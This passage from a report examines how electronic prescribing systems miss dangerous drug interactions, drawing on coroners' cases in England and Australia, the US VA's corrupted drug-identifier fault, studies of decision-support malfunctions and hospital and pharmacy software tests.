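The disagreement over whether the check was "standard" is mostly about what the word means. Oracle Health supplied the function with the product, but an alert appeared only if the customer enabled it. Field also described the check as a hard stop that users could override. Oracle Health objected that users cannot override a hard stop, and that its customers can choose either a hard stop or an alert that users can override.

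It is unclear how common the alert is elsewhere. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society (2025), citing its expert advisers, told Field that most hospital systems would have a duplication alert enabled. Oracle Health, which supplies more than 40 NHS trusts, reported that many of its customers had yet to use the function, partly to avoid alert fatigue. Both statements could be true, since other suppliers serve other hospitals. Junior doctors in Britain move between hospitals as they train, and a doctor used to the alert in one hospital may not realise that the next has turned it off.

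Since the death, the trust has blocked doctors from prescribing two paracetamol-containing products together, except for a single intravenous dose alongside regular tablets, a common combination after surgery. Nurses see alerts when doses are too frequent or too close together. According to Field, the block eliminated concurrent prescriptions, which is good evidence that this kind of alert could have prevented the original error.

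The trust may lose this hard stop in May 2027, when it moves to Epic, a system it will share with two neighbouring trusts. The shared system currently has no hard stop for duplicate paracetamol. The function is available, and the trust expects to carry over its safety features, but all three trusts must agree. If they did not, staff would lose a safeguard that had made this mistake almost impossible for about five years. They would then resemble the students whose alerts failed in Lyell and colleagues' experiment more closely than the staff who treated Hughes did.

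The missing alert was only one of several things that went wrong. Hughes had taken an over-the-counter product containing paracetamol before her admission, and staff did not add it to her medication history. They scored her as alert when she was confused, which delayed the response to her decline. After someone deleted the duplicate order, nobody considered whether it had already harmed her.

### When the second medicine was already on record

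In Australia, a woman died after receiving two blood thinners, although hospital staff had recorded both. Jean Crocker, 90, was taking warfarin when she hit her head in a fall at her care home in November 2022. Doctors at Box Hill Hospital in Melbourne suspected a heart attack and gave her enoxaparin, the second blood thinner. The two drugs reduce clotting in different ways and their effects add up, so this was a pharmacodynamic interaction as well as duplicate treatment.

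Several people knew that Crocker was taking warfarin. The care home's letter gave it as a reason for sending her to hospital, and the emergency registrar wrote "fall with headstrike on warfarin" when requesting a brain scan. A pharmacist entered it in the electronic record as a home medicine at 4:02 pm. A nurse gave her the first dose of enoxaparin at 5:39 pm. The next morning she had a large bleed around the brain, and she died a day later.

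In *Finding into Death Without Inquest* (2025), the coroner, Fitzgerald, found that the death was preventable and that the enoxaparin was the main factor. Radiologists had also missed a tiny bleed on the first scan. Fitzgerald's medical advisers thought this bleed could have grown without the enoxaparin, but that the double treatment made that growth much more likely.

The software gave no alert because it did not check new orders for blood thinners against home medicines. Such a check might still have missed the interaction, because cardiologists recommended enoxaparin at about 2:34 pm and a doctor may have ordered it before the pharmacist recorded the warfarin. In that case, the software would have had to check again when the pharmacist added it. Fitzgerald recommended an alert whenever staff enter two different blood thinners, in any form, which would cover this situation.

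Eastern Health's *Response to the Coroner's Recommendations* (2026) reports that the hospital's system now alerts clinicians when they prescribe two or more blood thinners, including home medicines. Eastern Health, which runs the hospital, declined to add an alert for every patient taking a blood thinner because staff already see so many alerts. It had earlier told Fitzgerald that prescribing warfarin and enoxaparin together was appropriate in nearly every instance, but her advisers considered the combination highly unusual and usually unsafe. Doctors sometimes give both for a few days because warfarin is slow to take effect, so an alert for the pair will sometimes be irrelevant.

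In a similar case at another Melbourne hospital in 2019, a 68-year-old man died after staff gave him both apixaban and enoxaparin. The coronial investigation attributed much of the failure to the prescribing software, according to the Australian medical news site the limbic. AusDoc's *Medical software blamed for fatal anticoagulant double-dosing error* describes a prescribing icon too small to see on a standard screen. A display that hides a second medicine can lead a doctor to miss it whether or not she expects an alert.

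### Alerts that appeared and made no difference

*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, a 2019 report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes a case that involved both missing information and an unnoticed alert. Ann Midson, who was 75 and had incurable cancer, injected herself daily with dalteparin, a blood thinner. In March 2018 a hospital doctor replaced it with apixaban tablets so that she would no longer need injections.

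The doctor stopped the patient's dalteparin in the hospital's system before ordering apixaban, so she was not due to receive both in the hospital. But staff had never entered her home medicines in the prescribing system, and her discharge summary did not mention that dalteparin had stopped. The day after she went home, a community pharmacy supplied more dalteparin on an existing prescription, and she took both drugs. The pharmacy had no record of the apixaban, so its software could not check the two drugs against each other.

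Ten days after Midson's discharge, her general practitioner added apixaban to her regular medicines. The practice's software would have compared it with dalteparin and displayed a warning, but the doctor did not notice one. HSIB's investigators watched a demonstration of the system and saw multiple recurring alerts. They also learned that each user could filter the warnings or turn them all off. Five days after the doctor added apixaban, a hospice nurse visited Midson at home and found that she was taking both medicines.

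Midson died three days after stopping both drugs. A later examination found no evidence of bleeding, and HSIB attributes her death to cancer, though the combination may have caused an earlier bleed in her gut. The investigators concluded that the mix-up could have happened with or without an electronic prescribing system, but that a well-configured one could have prevented it. Their conclusion is unusually direct evidence about reliance, and it counts against blaming the software for the original mistake.

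In 2011, a general practitioner in New Zealand prescribed the antifungal ketoconazole to an elderly care-home resident who was taking simvastatin. Ketoconazole blocks the same liver enzyme as clarithromycin, and its official data sheet lists the combination as contraindicated. *Prescription of contraindicated medication* (2016), a case note from the country's Health and Disability Commissioner (HDC), records that the pharmacy's software highlighted drug interactions but that nobody at the pharmacy contacted the doctor. According to HDC, the doctor prescribed ketoconazole again when the rash returned in 2012, and the pharmacy dispensed it the same day.

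A pharmacy alert protects the patient only if someone at the pharmacy acts on it. When a pharmacy dispenses a prescription without calling, the doctor cannot tell whether anyone checked it and found no problem. The second prescription may have seemed safer because the first was dispensed without incident, but HDC's account does not establish what the doctor thought.

### How often do interactions appear in coroners' reports?

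Of 500 consecutive prevention of future deaths reports published between April 2015 and September 2016, 99 raised concerns about medicines or how staff handled them (Ferner and Cox, 2019, *Preventing future deaths from medicines*).

Only some of the 99 cases involved interactions. Ferner and Cox describe ten of the cases, including damaged painkiller patches, missed doses and a blood thinner stopped a week too early. One of the ten was a fatal interaction between warfarin and a miconazole gel for oral thrush. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the ten can't be used to estimate how common interactions are.

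Even a full count of coroners' reports would probably understate the number of deaths. Before writing a report, a coroner has to hear about the death, recognise that medicines contributed and decide that action could prevent similar deaths. When an interaction causes a bleed or an abnormal heart rhythm in a sick patient, it can easily be mistaken for an effect of the illness. The reports also contain no count of patients who took the same drugs safely, so they can't be used to calculate the risk of any combination.

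Ferner and Cox obtained responses for 69 of the 99 cases and counted 201 actions that organisations had taken or proposed. The most common was staff education or training, with 44. The fatal interaction with miconazole gel led to national warnings, and Welsh authorities added it to training material for dentists and pharmacists. Training makes sense when clinicians do not know about an interaction, but it would have done little for Hughes or Crocker, whose clinicians already had the information they needed.

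### Was anyone relying on the alert?

These deaths are not clear examples of automation bias, because none of them shows what the clinicians would have done without alerts. The coroners in the Burgess and Gladstone cases found that the danger was not widely known, so reliance on the software could have mattered only if the doctors would otherwise have looked the medicines up. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study did so more often when they had no alerts, but there is no evidence that Burgess's doctors would have.

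Hughes's and Crocker's clinicians had the knowledge, so if they relied on the software, it was by paying less attention because no alert appeared. The investigators offered other explanations. Field blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, and a lack of professional curiosity. Fitzgerald's advisers pointed to poor handovers and inadequate medication reviews. Staff may also have relied on one another, which would look the same as trusting the software. A nurse has good reason to assume an order is safe when a doctor has signed it and a pharmacist has reviewed it.

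The number of people who missed the duplicate in Hughes's case is weak evidence that they were careless or relied on one another. Coroners rarely see cases where the fourth or fifth person catches the mistake, because those patients usually survive. If five people check every order, the fatal errors will mostly be the ones all five missed, even if each person is careful and none relies on the others.

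Delay makes it harder to find out what clinicians were thinking. Among the 53 reports with usable dates in Ferner and Cox's sample, coroners took a median of 240 days from the death to issue a report, and the longest took 1,027. Field's report came out three years and nine months after Hughes died. Even then, NHS England was assuming that the alert had been off, and Oracle Health learned of the inquest only when it received the report. The organisations that reply also have reputations to protect, which is a reason to trust their descriptions of how the software works more than their judgements about who or what was at fault.

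The published findings on Burgess, Hughes and Crocker do not record that anyone asked the prescribers what they had expected the software to do. Investigators could get better evidence by asking prescribers soon after the event which alerts they expected to see, and by checking the system's logs for which alerts had appeared and whether anyone had opened a drug reference.

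## How can interaction checking break without anyone noticing?

An interaction check depends on drug codes, medication lists and links between computer systems. A fault in any of these can stop alerts without giving users any sign that something is wrong. One such silent failure at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, lasted almost two and a half years. Staff discovered it only because it also produced a false alert.

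### How the VA's drug identifiers went wrong

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began replacing its decades-old record system with one from Cerner, now Oracle Health. By 2023, five sites had the new system and 166 medical centres still had the old one. Veterans can get care at any of them, so the two systems have to share medication lists. The main account of what went wrong is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

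When the systems work properly, the check takes four steps:

1. Every medicine in the VA has its own identifying number. The number is arbitrary, so nobody can tell from its digits which drug it stands for.
2. When a clinician at a new-system site prescribes a medicine, the new system sends the prescription and its number to a shared database, the Health Data Repository.
3. When the same patient visits an old-system hospital and a clinician there orders another medicine, the old software retrieves the numbers from the repository.
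4. The old software compares the new order with those medicines and displays an alert if it finds an interaction, an allergy or a duplicate.

An error in Oracle Health's code corrupted the second step for prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacies, which supply about 80% of its outpatient medicines. When a pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, the repository could store the same number for different medicines. Patients still received the right medicines and the records at the new sites were correct, but the copy that hospitals on the old system used was wrong.

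Suppose a veteran in Spokane gets simvastatin and folic acid by post, and the repository records both under the number for folic acid. He then develops a chest infection and visits a hospital that still uses the old system, where a doctor orders clarithromycin, which interacts with simvastatin. The software compares clarithromycin only with folic acid, finds no interaction and shows no alert. The same error produces a false alert if the wrong number belongs to a drug that interacts with the new order.

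A false alert exposed the fault. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an old-system hospital ordered a medicine and got an alert about an interaction with a drug from one of the new sites. Staff recognised that the drugs do not interact, and VA specialists found the wrong numbers later that day. Oracle Health patched the code on 7 April. By then, each new site had been sending wrong numbers since it started using the system, beginning with Spokane on 24 October 2020.

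The patch corrected only new prescriptions. The repository still held wrong data for about 120,000 patients, and about 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at hospitals using the old system. The VA's pharmacy council asked Oracle Health to resend the correct data, but by November 2023 the council had withdrawn the request and decided to let the old prescriptions expire. The VA expected to deactivate the last of the wrong records in August 2024, 16 months after the patch.

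### Why testing missed the error

Oracle Health had tested the connection before using it, following a plan the VA devised. The plan focused on getting data from the new system to the repository and did not include checking that the data were accurate when a hospital on the old system retrieved them.

A prescription with the wrong number can pass a transmission test because it arrives complete and in the right format. To catch the error, a tester would have had to order an interacting drug at a hospital using the old system and check whether an alert appeared. Even that test could have missed the error if the test patient had only one mail-order prescription, because the error arose only when the pharmacy processed several together.

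While investigating the wrong numbers, the VA found more faults in the same connection. Some information about medicines and allergies reached the repository incorrectly or twice, and some never reached it. Staff at a hospital still using the old system could therefore see a discontinued medicine listed as active, or not see a current one. Alerts for allergies and duplicates could fail to appear, or appear for the wrong drug. The VA's patient safety centre warned staff about these faults in June 2023, when no fix was available.

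The VA could not work out which patients these additional faults had affected, so it classified everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new site as at risk. By September 2023, that was roughly 250,000 people, of whom about 190,000 had a prescription, 126,000 had a recorded allergy, and 68,000 had both. This total is an upper limit on the number of patients affected by then. Many of them probably had correct data, and wrong data could endanger them only if they went to an old-system hospital.

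### Checking by hand

From the day of the discovery, VA leaders told clinicians at old-system hospitals to check for interactions by hand when prescribing for anyone who had been a patient at a new site. The manual check had several steps and required a drug reference. One VA leader told the inspectors that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 medicines or more, and a clinician would have to check a new order against each of them.

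Clinicians also had to know that the patient had visited a new site. In June 2023, the VA offered hospitals an optional software reminder for this. Every hospital acknowledged the safety notice, but the inspectors found that VA leaders could not confirm that individual clinicians had received the instructions or were following them.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that they were, because the students seldom opened the right reference page when an alert failed, despite instructions always to double-check. The VA's clinicians may have done better because they had a warning about a specific fault in a specific group of patients, but they also had much less time than the students.

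### Was anyone harmed?

The Inspector General's report does not establish whether the wrong numbers harmed any of the 67,000 patients, and as of December 2023 the VA did not know either. A senior official knew of no comprehensive plan to review their care. The VA also had not told patients about the risk. A review team had drafted a letter that mentioned "some issues" with how the systems communicate and asked patients to bring their medicines to appointments, but the plan for sending it included neither a date nor a person responsible.

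The VA Office of Inspector General has since closed all nine of the report's recommendations, the last in August 2025. One, closed in May 2025, called for the VA to decide whether to review affected patients for harm and to carry out such a review. The public notice of that closure includes no findings about harm.

The report describes one patient in detail, whose case involved missing data but not a missed interaction. A brain injury had left the patient unable to make enough of the hormone cortisol, and the patient needed prednisone every day to replace it. In spring 2023, the patient entered a residential treatment programme at an old-system site. A new-system site had issued the latest prednisone prescription about a month earlier, but it did not appear in the old system, so staff thought the treatment had ended and did not order the drug. On the fifth day, the patient felt faint, had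 trouble focusing, and told a nurse about needing prednisone for life. An emergency room supplied the drug that day.

The interaction check doesn't cover medicines that are missing from the record, so the same fault could have hidden a dangerous combination. The report gives no example of this, and no evidence about whether clinicians at old-system hospitals were relying on alerts. It shows that the check was unreliable for tens of thousands of patients while their clinicians had no reason to doubt it, but not how many interactions the clinicians missed or how many they would have caught if they had never had alerts.

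### The rollout resumes

The VA halted most of its rollout in April 2023 and resumed it in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments* (2026). Thirteen more hospitals had switched by the end of October. The VA plans to add 26 more in 2027, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The VA aims to finish in 2031. Until then, hospitals on the old and new systems will share patients, so their interaction checks will still depend on medication data from both. The VA planned to deal with the remaining data faults by redesigning the connection between the systems, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation on correcting the data in February 2025.

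Another safety check, this one for doses rather than interactions, failed later that year. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* (Donovan Smith and Butler) reports that on 5 September 2025 the VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use a tool that verifies doses, because "users cannot verify which content is correct". Someone had first reported the problem eight weeks earlier, and clinicians could have kept relying on the tool throughout that time. A VA spokesman called such notices routine. He said that none of the incidents the reporters cited had affected patient care and that most had lasted only a few hours.

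Auditors still have concerns about the programme, though few involve alerts. In November 2026, GAO found that the VA had not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations, and it singled out the lack of a complete schedule. That August, Congressman Baumgartner (2026) wrote to the VA's secretary that seven of the Inspector General's recommendations, all from other audits, were still open. FedScoop reported that these cover matters such as performance incidents, scheduling and the transfer of records.

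MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026) reports that Paul Lawrence, the VA's deputy secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been no critical patient safety issues since the new launches began, and that the VA now transfers prescriptions to the new system with more than 99.9% accuracy. At 99.9% accuracy, a transfer of a million prescriptions would still contain 1,000 errors.

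Safety reports from staff rise after a hospital switches systems. The VA's secretary, Doug Collins, attributes this to better reporting and sees no matching rise in harm, according to FedScoop's *VA secretary*. An organisation of VA nurses objects that reports peak at three times their earlier level and are still elevated two years later. Neither side's figures are a good measure of silent failures, because staff can report only the problems they notice. Reported problems can also take a long time to fix. At a House hearing in November 2026, an Oracle executive estimated that 1,000 to 1,800 patient safety tickets were more than 90 days old, according to FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors*.

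### The alert that stopped recognising its drug

The VA's error was unusual in scale, but much smaller changes to drug codes can also disable an alert. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disrupt the thyroid gland. The hospital's software was supposed to recommend a thyroid test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

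In November 2009, someone changed amiodarone's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still applied only to patients with code 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

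Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the software to other researchers and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. His team then examined records of how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared, and investigated three more malfunctions. They estimated the size of each malfunction by using data from normal periods to predict how many alerts should have appeared while it lasted.

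| Alert | Cause | Effect | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | About 9,800 alerts missing | 39 months | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | About 177,000 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers, years later |
| Many reminders at once | Software upgrade | About 859,000 extra alerts | A few days | Users, immediately |
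| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | Failure of a separate drug classification service | About 70,000 extra alerts | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so these faults affected fewer patients than the alert counts suggest. The two faults that removed alerts each lasted more than two years, while users quickly reported the two that added alerts. One of those appeared after a software upgrade, when a healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders to order mammograms and cholesterol tests.

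The lead-test fault occurred because someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying any values, so no child could meet them. The hospital's change log did not mention the edit, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find it. Someone removed the conditions in 2011, also without recording the change.

None of these four malfunctions involved an interaction alert. Two were in reminders to order a test, one was in a reminder to prescribe a drug, and the upgrade affected many kinds of reminders. The amiodarone case is the most relevant to interactions, because interaction checks also identify drugs by code. If a hospital changes a drug's code and nobody updates the knowledge base, the software can no longer match the drug to its interactions.

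### How common are these malfunctions?

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who responded, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction in decision support, and 19 had malfunctions at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 officers. Only two officers were very confident that they could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

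The 93% figure can't be generalized to all hospitals, because the researchers recruited through a professional mailing list, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been keener to respond. It also covers every kind of decision support, not just interaction alerts, although 28 of the 29 sites used those. The figure could also be too low, since the two officers who reported no malfunctions may have had some that nobody noticed.

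*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American healthcare organisations, collected through interviews, an online form, and analysis of how often alerts appeared and why users overrode them. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule (14 cases), flaws in its design (11), new codes that nobody had added to the rule (10) and software defects (10). Another seven malfunctions arose when staff moved rules between test systems and the live one. One organisation had to turn on its flu vaccine alert by hand every year, and in two separate years the alert never appeared because the employee responsible was on leave.

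In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had been faulty since its launch, and in the other 31 it had worked at first and broken later. Alerts that break later are more dangerous for clinicians who rely on them, because those clinicians have seen the alert work and have good reason to expect it to keep working.

In 33 of the 68 cases, alerts appeared when they should not have, and in 18 they failed to appear. These numbers probably understate the share of malfunctions that remove alerts, because users reported 37 of the cases and are much more likely to report a false alert than a missing one. The collection also has little direct connection to drug interactions, since most of the examples in the paper are reminders to order a test, a vaccine or a treatment.

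### Tablets, injections and eye drops

Software can also identify the right drug but mishandle how the patient takes it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine such errors. Several organisations, for example, had an alert that recommended a beta-blocker for certain heart patients who were not taking one. The software counted timolol eye drops, a beta-blocker used for glaucoma, as heart treatment, so no alert appeared for patients who used them.

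In one of the nine errors, an organisation had an alert for patients on more than one blood thinner but had set its system to ignore duplicates taken by different routes. A doctor could therefore add an injected blood thinner to an oral one, a dangerous combination, without seeing an alert. Jean Crocker received this kind of combination in Melbourne, where the alert was missing for a different reason.

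The setting made sense for some drugs. A patient can safely use ketoconazole shampoo while taking ketoconazole tablets, and an alert about it would only add to alert fatigue. The mistake was applying the same setting to every drug. Wright and colleagues recommend deciding for each drug whether the route matters.

Two of the other errors also involved drug combinations but produced false alerts. One warned about duplicate steroids when the patient was only using a steroid cream or eye drops, and the other warned against combining anaesthetics when one was just for the skin. The remaining six errors affected reminders, monitoring alerts, a vaccine scheduling tool and a tool for recruiting patients to a trial.

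### Why missing alerts go unreported

A false alert interrupts someone, who may complain about it. Users exposed three of the nine route errors by typing objections such as "stupid EPIC reminder" when they overrode the alerts. By contrast, nobody complained when one organisation's alert about stop-smoking treatment failed to appear for patients who used a nasal spray for dry eyes. The alert failed because the spray contains the same drug as a stop-smoking tablet. One of the researchers found the error after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check.

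Even an attentive doctor would struggle to notice that one alert had disappeared. Suppose she normally sees an alert for a particular drug pair $\lambda$ times a year, at random intervals. If the check is working, the probability that she sees none in $t$ years is

$$P(\text{no alerts}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If a doctor normally sees a particular interaction alert twice a year, there is a 37% chance that six months will pass without one, and a 14% chance that a whole year will. She would have to go about 2.3 years without seeing the alert before the probability of such a gap fell below 1% and chance was no longer a plausible explanation. In a hospital with 500 such doctors, the alert would normally appear nearly three times a day, so two days without it would be just as suspicious. The hospital would notice the gap only if the alerts were being counted, and automatically monitoring how often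 they appear is one way to detect malfunctions.

Counting alerts works less well for detecting a fault that removes only some of them. At the VA's old-system hospitals, the check still worked for medicines those hospitals had prescribed themselves, so clinicians still saw interaction alerts. False alerts may also have offset some of those the wrong numbers removed, which would have hidden the change in the total.

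The VA case also suggests that users do not always report false alerts. The wrong numbers had probably been producing false alerts for a long time before March 2023, but nobody had traced one to its cause. Clinicians who see many irrelevant interaction alerts have little reason to treat a false one as a sign of a fault. When the patient who needed prednisone entered the treatment programme, the software displayed an incorrect interaction alert for another medicine. The nurse practitioner overrode it, giving the reason "renewal of current therapy".

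### Outages that users can see, and ones they can't

An outage of the whole record system can harm patients in many ways, but it is unlikely to make a doctor think that the software has checked a prescription, because everyone knows the system is down. For example, a case manager in Spokane told Donovan Smith and Butler that he lost access to his patients' records for two days after a software update.

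Part of a system can also go down while the rest appears normal. In one of the 68 cases that Wright and colleagues collected, a hospital used an outside service to assess whether orders for scans were appropriate. A faulty connection blocked the service's results for four days, and an alert that had appeared more than 1,000 times a day disappeared. Nobody complained, and the hospital learned of the problem from automatic monitoring. An interaction check that depends on an outside service could fail in the same way.

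Prescribers probably cope better with an outage they know about than with one they don't. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed far fewer dangerous orders when they knew the software would not check them than when they had alerts but the one they needed did not appear. False alerts may explain part of that gap. But when an outage takes down the whole record, doctors may also lose the patient's medication list, which makes interactions harder to find even for a doctor looking for them.

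## How many dangerous interactions do working systems fail to flag?

In tests at American hospitals between 2017 and 2019, prescribing software gave no alert for about a quarter of the dangerous drug interactions that testers entered. Most of these gaps probably came from how hospitals had set up their software, because one commercial knowledge base recognised every interaction in the test when all its alerts were on. Few were breakdowns like those that hid alerts at the VA.

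### How a simulated-patient test works

Testers measure a system's sensitivity, the share of dangerous orders it flags, by entering known dangerous orders for fictitious patients. A hospital can't measure this by counting its alerts, because it has no list of the dangerous orders that went through without one.

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes safety grades for hospitals, runs a test of their prescribing systems. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Each hospital receives records for 10 to 14 invented patients, including diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and enters them into its live prescribing system. A clinician then orders a set of medicines for these patients and writes down whatever the software displays. For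 a patient on simvastatin, the test might include an order for itraconazole, an antifungal that raises simvastatin levels.

The score is the share of dangerous orders that produce a correct alert. The calculation leaves out an order if the hospital doesn't offer the drug, but counts it as a miss if the software has no check for that type of problem. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) report in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* that almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a medicine injured or killed someone.

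The score probably overestimates how sensitive the system is in practice. The testers enter each patient's medicines themselves, so the list is complete, whereas a real patient's list may lack a drug that another clinic prescribed. The test also concentrates on common, serious errors, which a knowledge base is more likely to cover than obscure ones.

### What American hospitals scored

Classen and colleagues analyzed 8,657 test results from 2,314 hospitals and found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. At the 2018 average, the software still missed about one dangerous order in three. Part of the rise may reflect a change in which hospitals took the test, since their number grew from 157 to 1,812.

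The overall score combines checks that perform very differently. In 2018, hospitals' software caught 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis. Interaction checks score between the two. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate interaction score for 112 hospitals, and Co and colleagues give one for hospitals that use Medi-Span, a commercial knowledge base.

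| Hospitals | Year | Interactions flagged | All dangerous orders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 hospitals | 2017–2018 | 77.5% | 67.3% |
| Medi-Span users | 2017 | 77.6% | 61.1% |
| Medi-Span users | 2018 | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Medi-Span users | 2019 | 72.3% | 68.8% |

The overall scores for Medi-Span users leave out checks that involve laboratory results or drug monitoring, so they are not quite comparable with the figure for the 112 hospitals.

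On these figures, 22% to 28% of dangerous interactions produced no alert. It is unclear why the interaction score fell in 2019 while the overall score rose. Some hospitals may have raised their severity thresholds to reduce the number of alerts, but the scores alone can't show whether they did. In 2018, the software at Medi-Span hospitals gave an alert for only 81.2% of orders that could have killed the patient.

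Interaction scores also varied widely around the averages, from 0% to 100% among individual Medi-Span hospitals in 2018. A hospital that scored 0% either had turned off its interaction alerts or had a fault it didn't know about, and the test can't show which.

Newer results look better but don't show drug interactions separately, because Leapfrog now scores them together with duplicate treatments. Co and colleagues report recent overall scores of around 75%. In 2025, 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard, up from 66% in 2018 (Leapfrog Group, *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*, 2026).

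That 90% is easy to misread, because a hospital can meet the standard with software that misses two in five of the test's dangerous orders. Under the requirements in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the software must flag at least 60% of those orders, and clinicians must enter at least 85% of medication orders by computer. In 2015, software had to flag only half of the dangerous orders, and about 64% of hospitals fully met the standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%*.

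### What the scores imply for a doctor who relies on alerts

The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed 8.3% of dangerous orders when a correct alert appeared and 77.8% when it failed. If doctors behaved the same way in a hospital whose software flags 78% of dangerous orders, they would miss

$$8.3 \times 0.78 + 77.8 \times 0.22 \approx 23.6\%$$

of them, about half the 49.1% that the students missed without alerts. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining misses would involve orders that produced no alert.

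The break-even point in that experiment was a sensitivity of about 41%, and some hospitals fall below it. In 2018, hospitals' scores averaged 65.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.4 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 5% of hospitals, or roughly 100 of the 1,812 tested, scored below 41%. A doctor at one of those hospitals who trusted the alerts as much as the students did would miss more dangerous orders than a doctor with no alerts.

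This estimate is rough because the test covers a different mix of errors from the experiment, and because doctors whose software seldom flags anything may learn not to trust it. But they could learn this only from the errors they notice. A doctor who moves from a hospital scoring 90% to one scoring 30% will see nothing on the screen that indicates missing alerts are more dangerous there.

### England's hospital test

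England has a similar test, the ePrescribing Risk and Safety Evaluation tool (ePRaSE), which also uses invented patients, along with prescribing scenarios that researchers had already validated (Heed, Watson and colleagues, 2025, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Acceptability and Usability of the e-Prescribing Risk*). In *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems* (Klein, Tsanas and colleagues, 2025), 68 pharmacists from 45 NHS trusts used ePRaSE to test 13 systems. The systems' ability to identify risky orders varied considerably, even between trusts that used the same system. Because the pharmacists volunteered, the sample may overrepresent trusts that take prescribing safety seriously.

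English investigators have pressed for wider use of the tool for years. HSIB recommended that the health service consider requiring its use every year. The official response was that a pilot had revealed accessibility problems and that a longer pilot would come before any final decision. In *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), HSIB's successor, HSSIB, still only encouraged trusts and software suppliers to take part. It found no core national safety standards for the design or purchase of hospital prescribing software, which leaves each trust to work out its own safety requirements. HSSIB recommended that the health service set minimum requirements.

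### Software in English pharmacies

A pharmacy's software can catch an interaction that the prescriber's software missed. Ojeleye, Avery and Boyd tested six systems used by community pharmacies in England (*Assessing the safety features of electronic patient medication record systems*, 2014). In late 2012 they entered 28 scenarios into each. Twelve were dangerous combinations of medicines, twelve were other hazards such as overdoses and allergies, and four were safe prescriptions that should not have triggered an alert.

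| Type of scenario | Checks across six systems | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combination | 72 | 67 (93%) |
| Other hazard | 72 | 20 (28%) |
| Safe prescription | 24 | 9 (38%) |

The systems were good at detecting dangerous combinations and poor at almost everything else. Even the 28% figure overstates how well they did, because five of those 20 alerts were a general warning about methotrexate, a drug patients should take weekly. The warning appeared whether the pharmacist entered a weekly dose or a dangerous daily one.

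The five misses had different explanations. Two systems gave no alert when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, was prescribed clarithromycin. One of those two, along with a third system, missed a duplication of paracetamol, the same kind of mistake that led to Paula Hughes's death in London. A fourth system missed the combination of the antidepressant fluoxetine and the herbal remedy St John's wort because the remedy's name was not linked to any product in that system. This was a fault in how the software identified drugs rather than a judgement about the interaction.

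Systems that gave more false alerts did not reliably miss fewer dangerous combinations. The one system with no false alerts missed two of the twelve combinations, but a system with three false alerts also missed one. Two systems caught all twelve, one with a single false alert and the other with two.

These tests are not enough to show that pharmacy software catches more interactions than hospital software. The English test used only twelve combinations, most of them well known, and the results are 14 years old. Hospitals may also filter their alerts more heavily than pharmacies do, but neither set of tests examined this.

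*Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management* reports what happened at the pharmacy counter, which software tests do not show. People posing as patients made 134 visits to pharmacies in Saudi Arabia and presented pairs of drugs that interact. Pharmacists recognised the interaction in 14.9% of visits and consulted reference material in 5.2%. Most dispensed the drugs without requesting a prescription, so the result may not apply to pharmacies where prescriptions routinely go through an interaction check.

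### Why one system flags a pair and another doesn't

Clarithromycin raises the level of digoxin in the blood, which can poison the patient. Four of the six English pharmacy systems gave an alert for the pair. Ojeleye and colleagues did not investigate why the other two gave none, but a system can miss a pair like this because of what its knowledge base contains or how it is configured.

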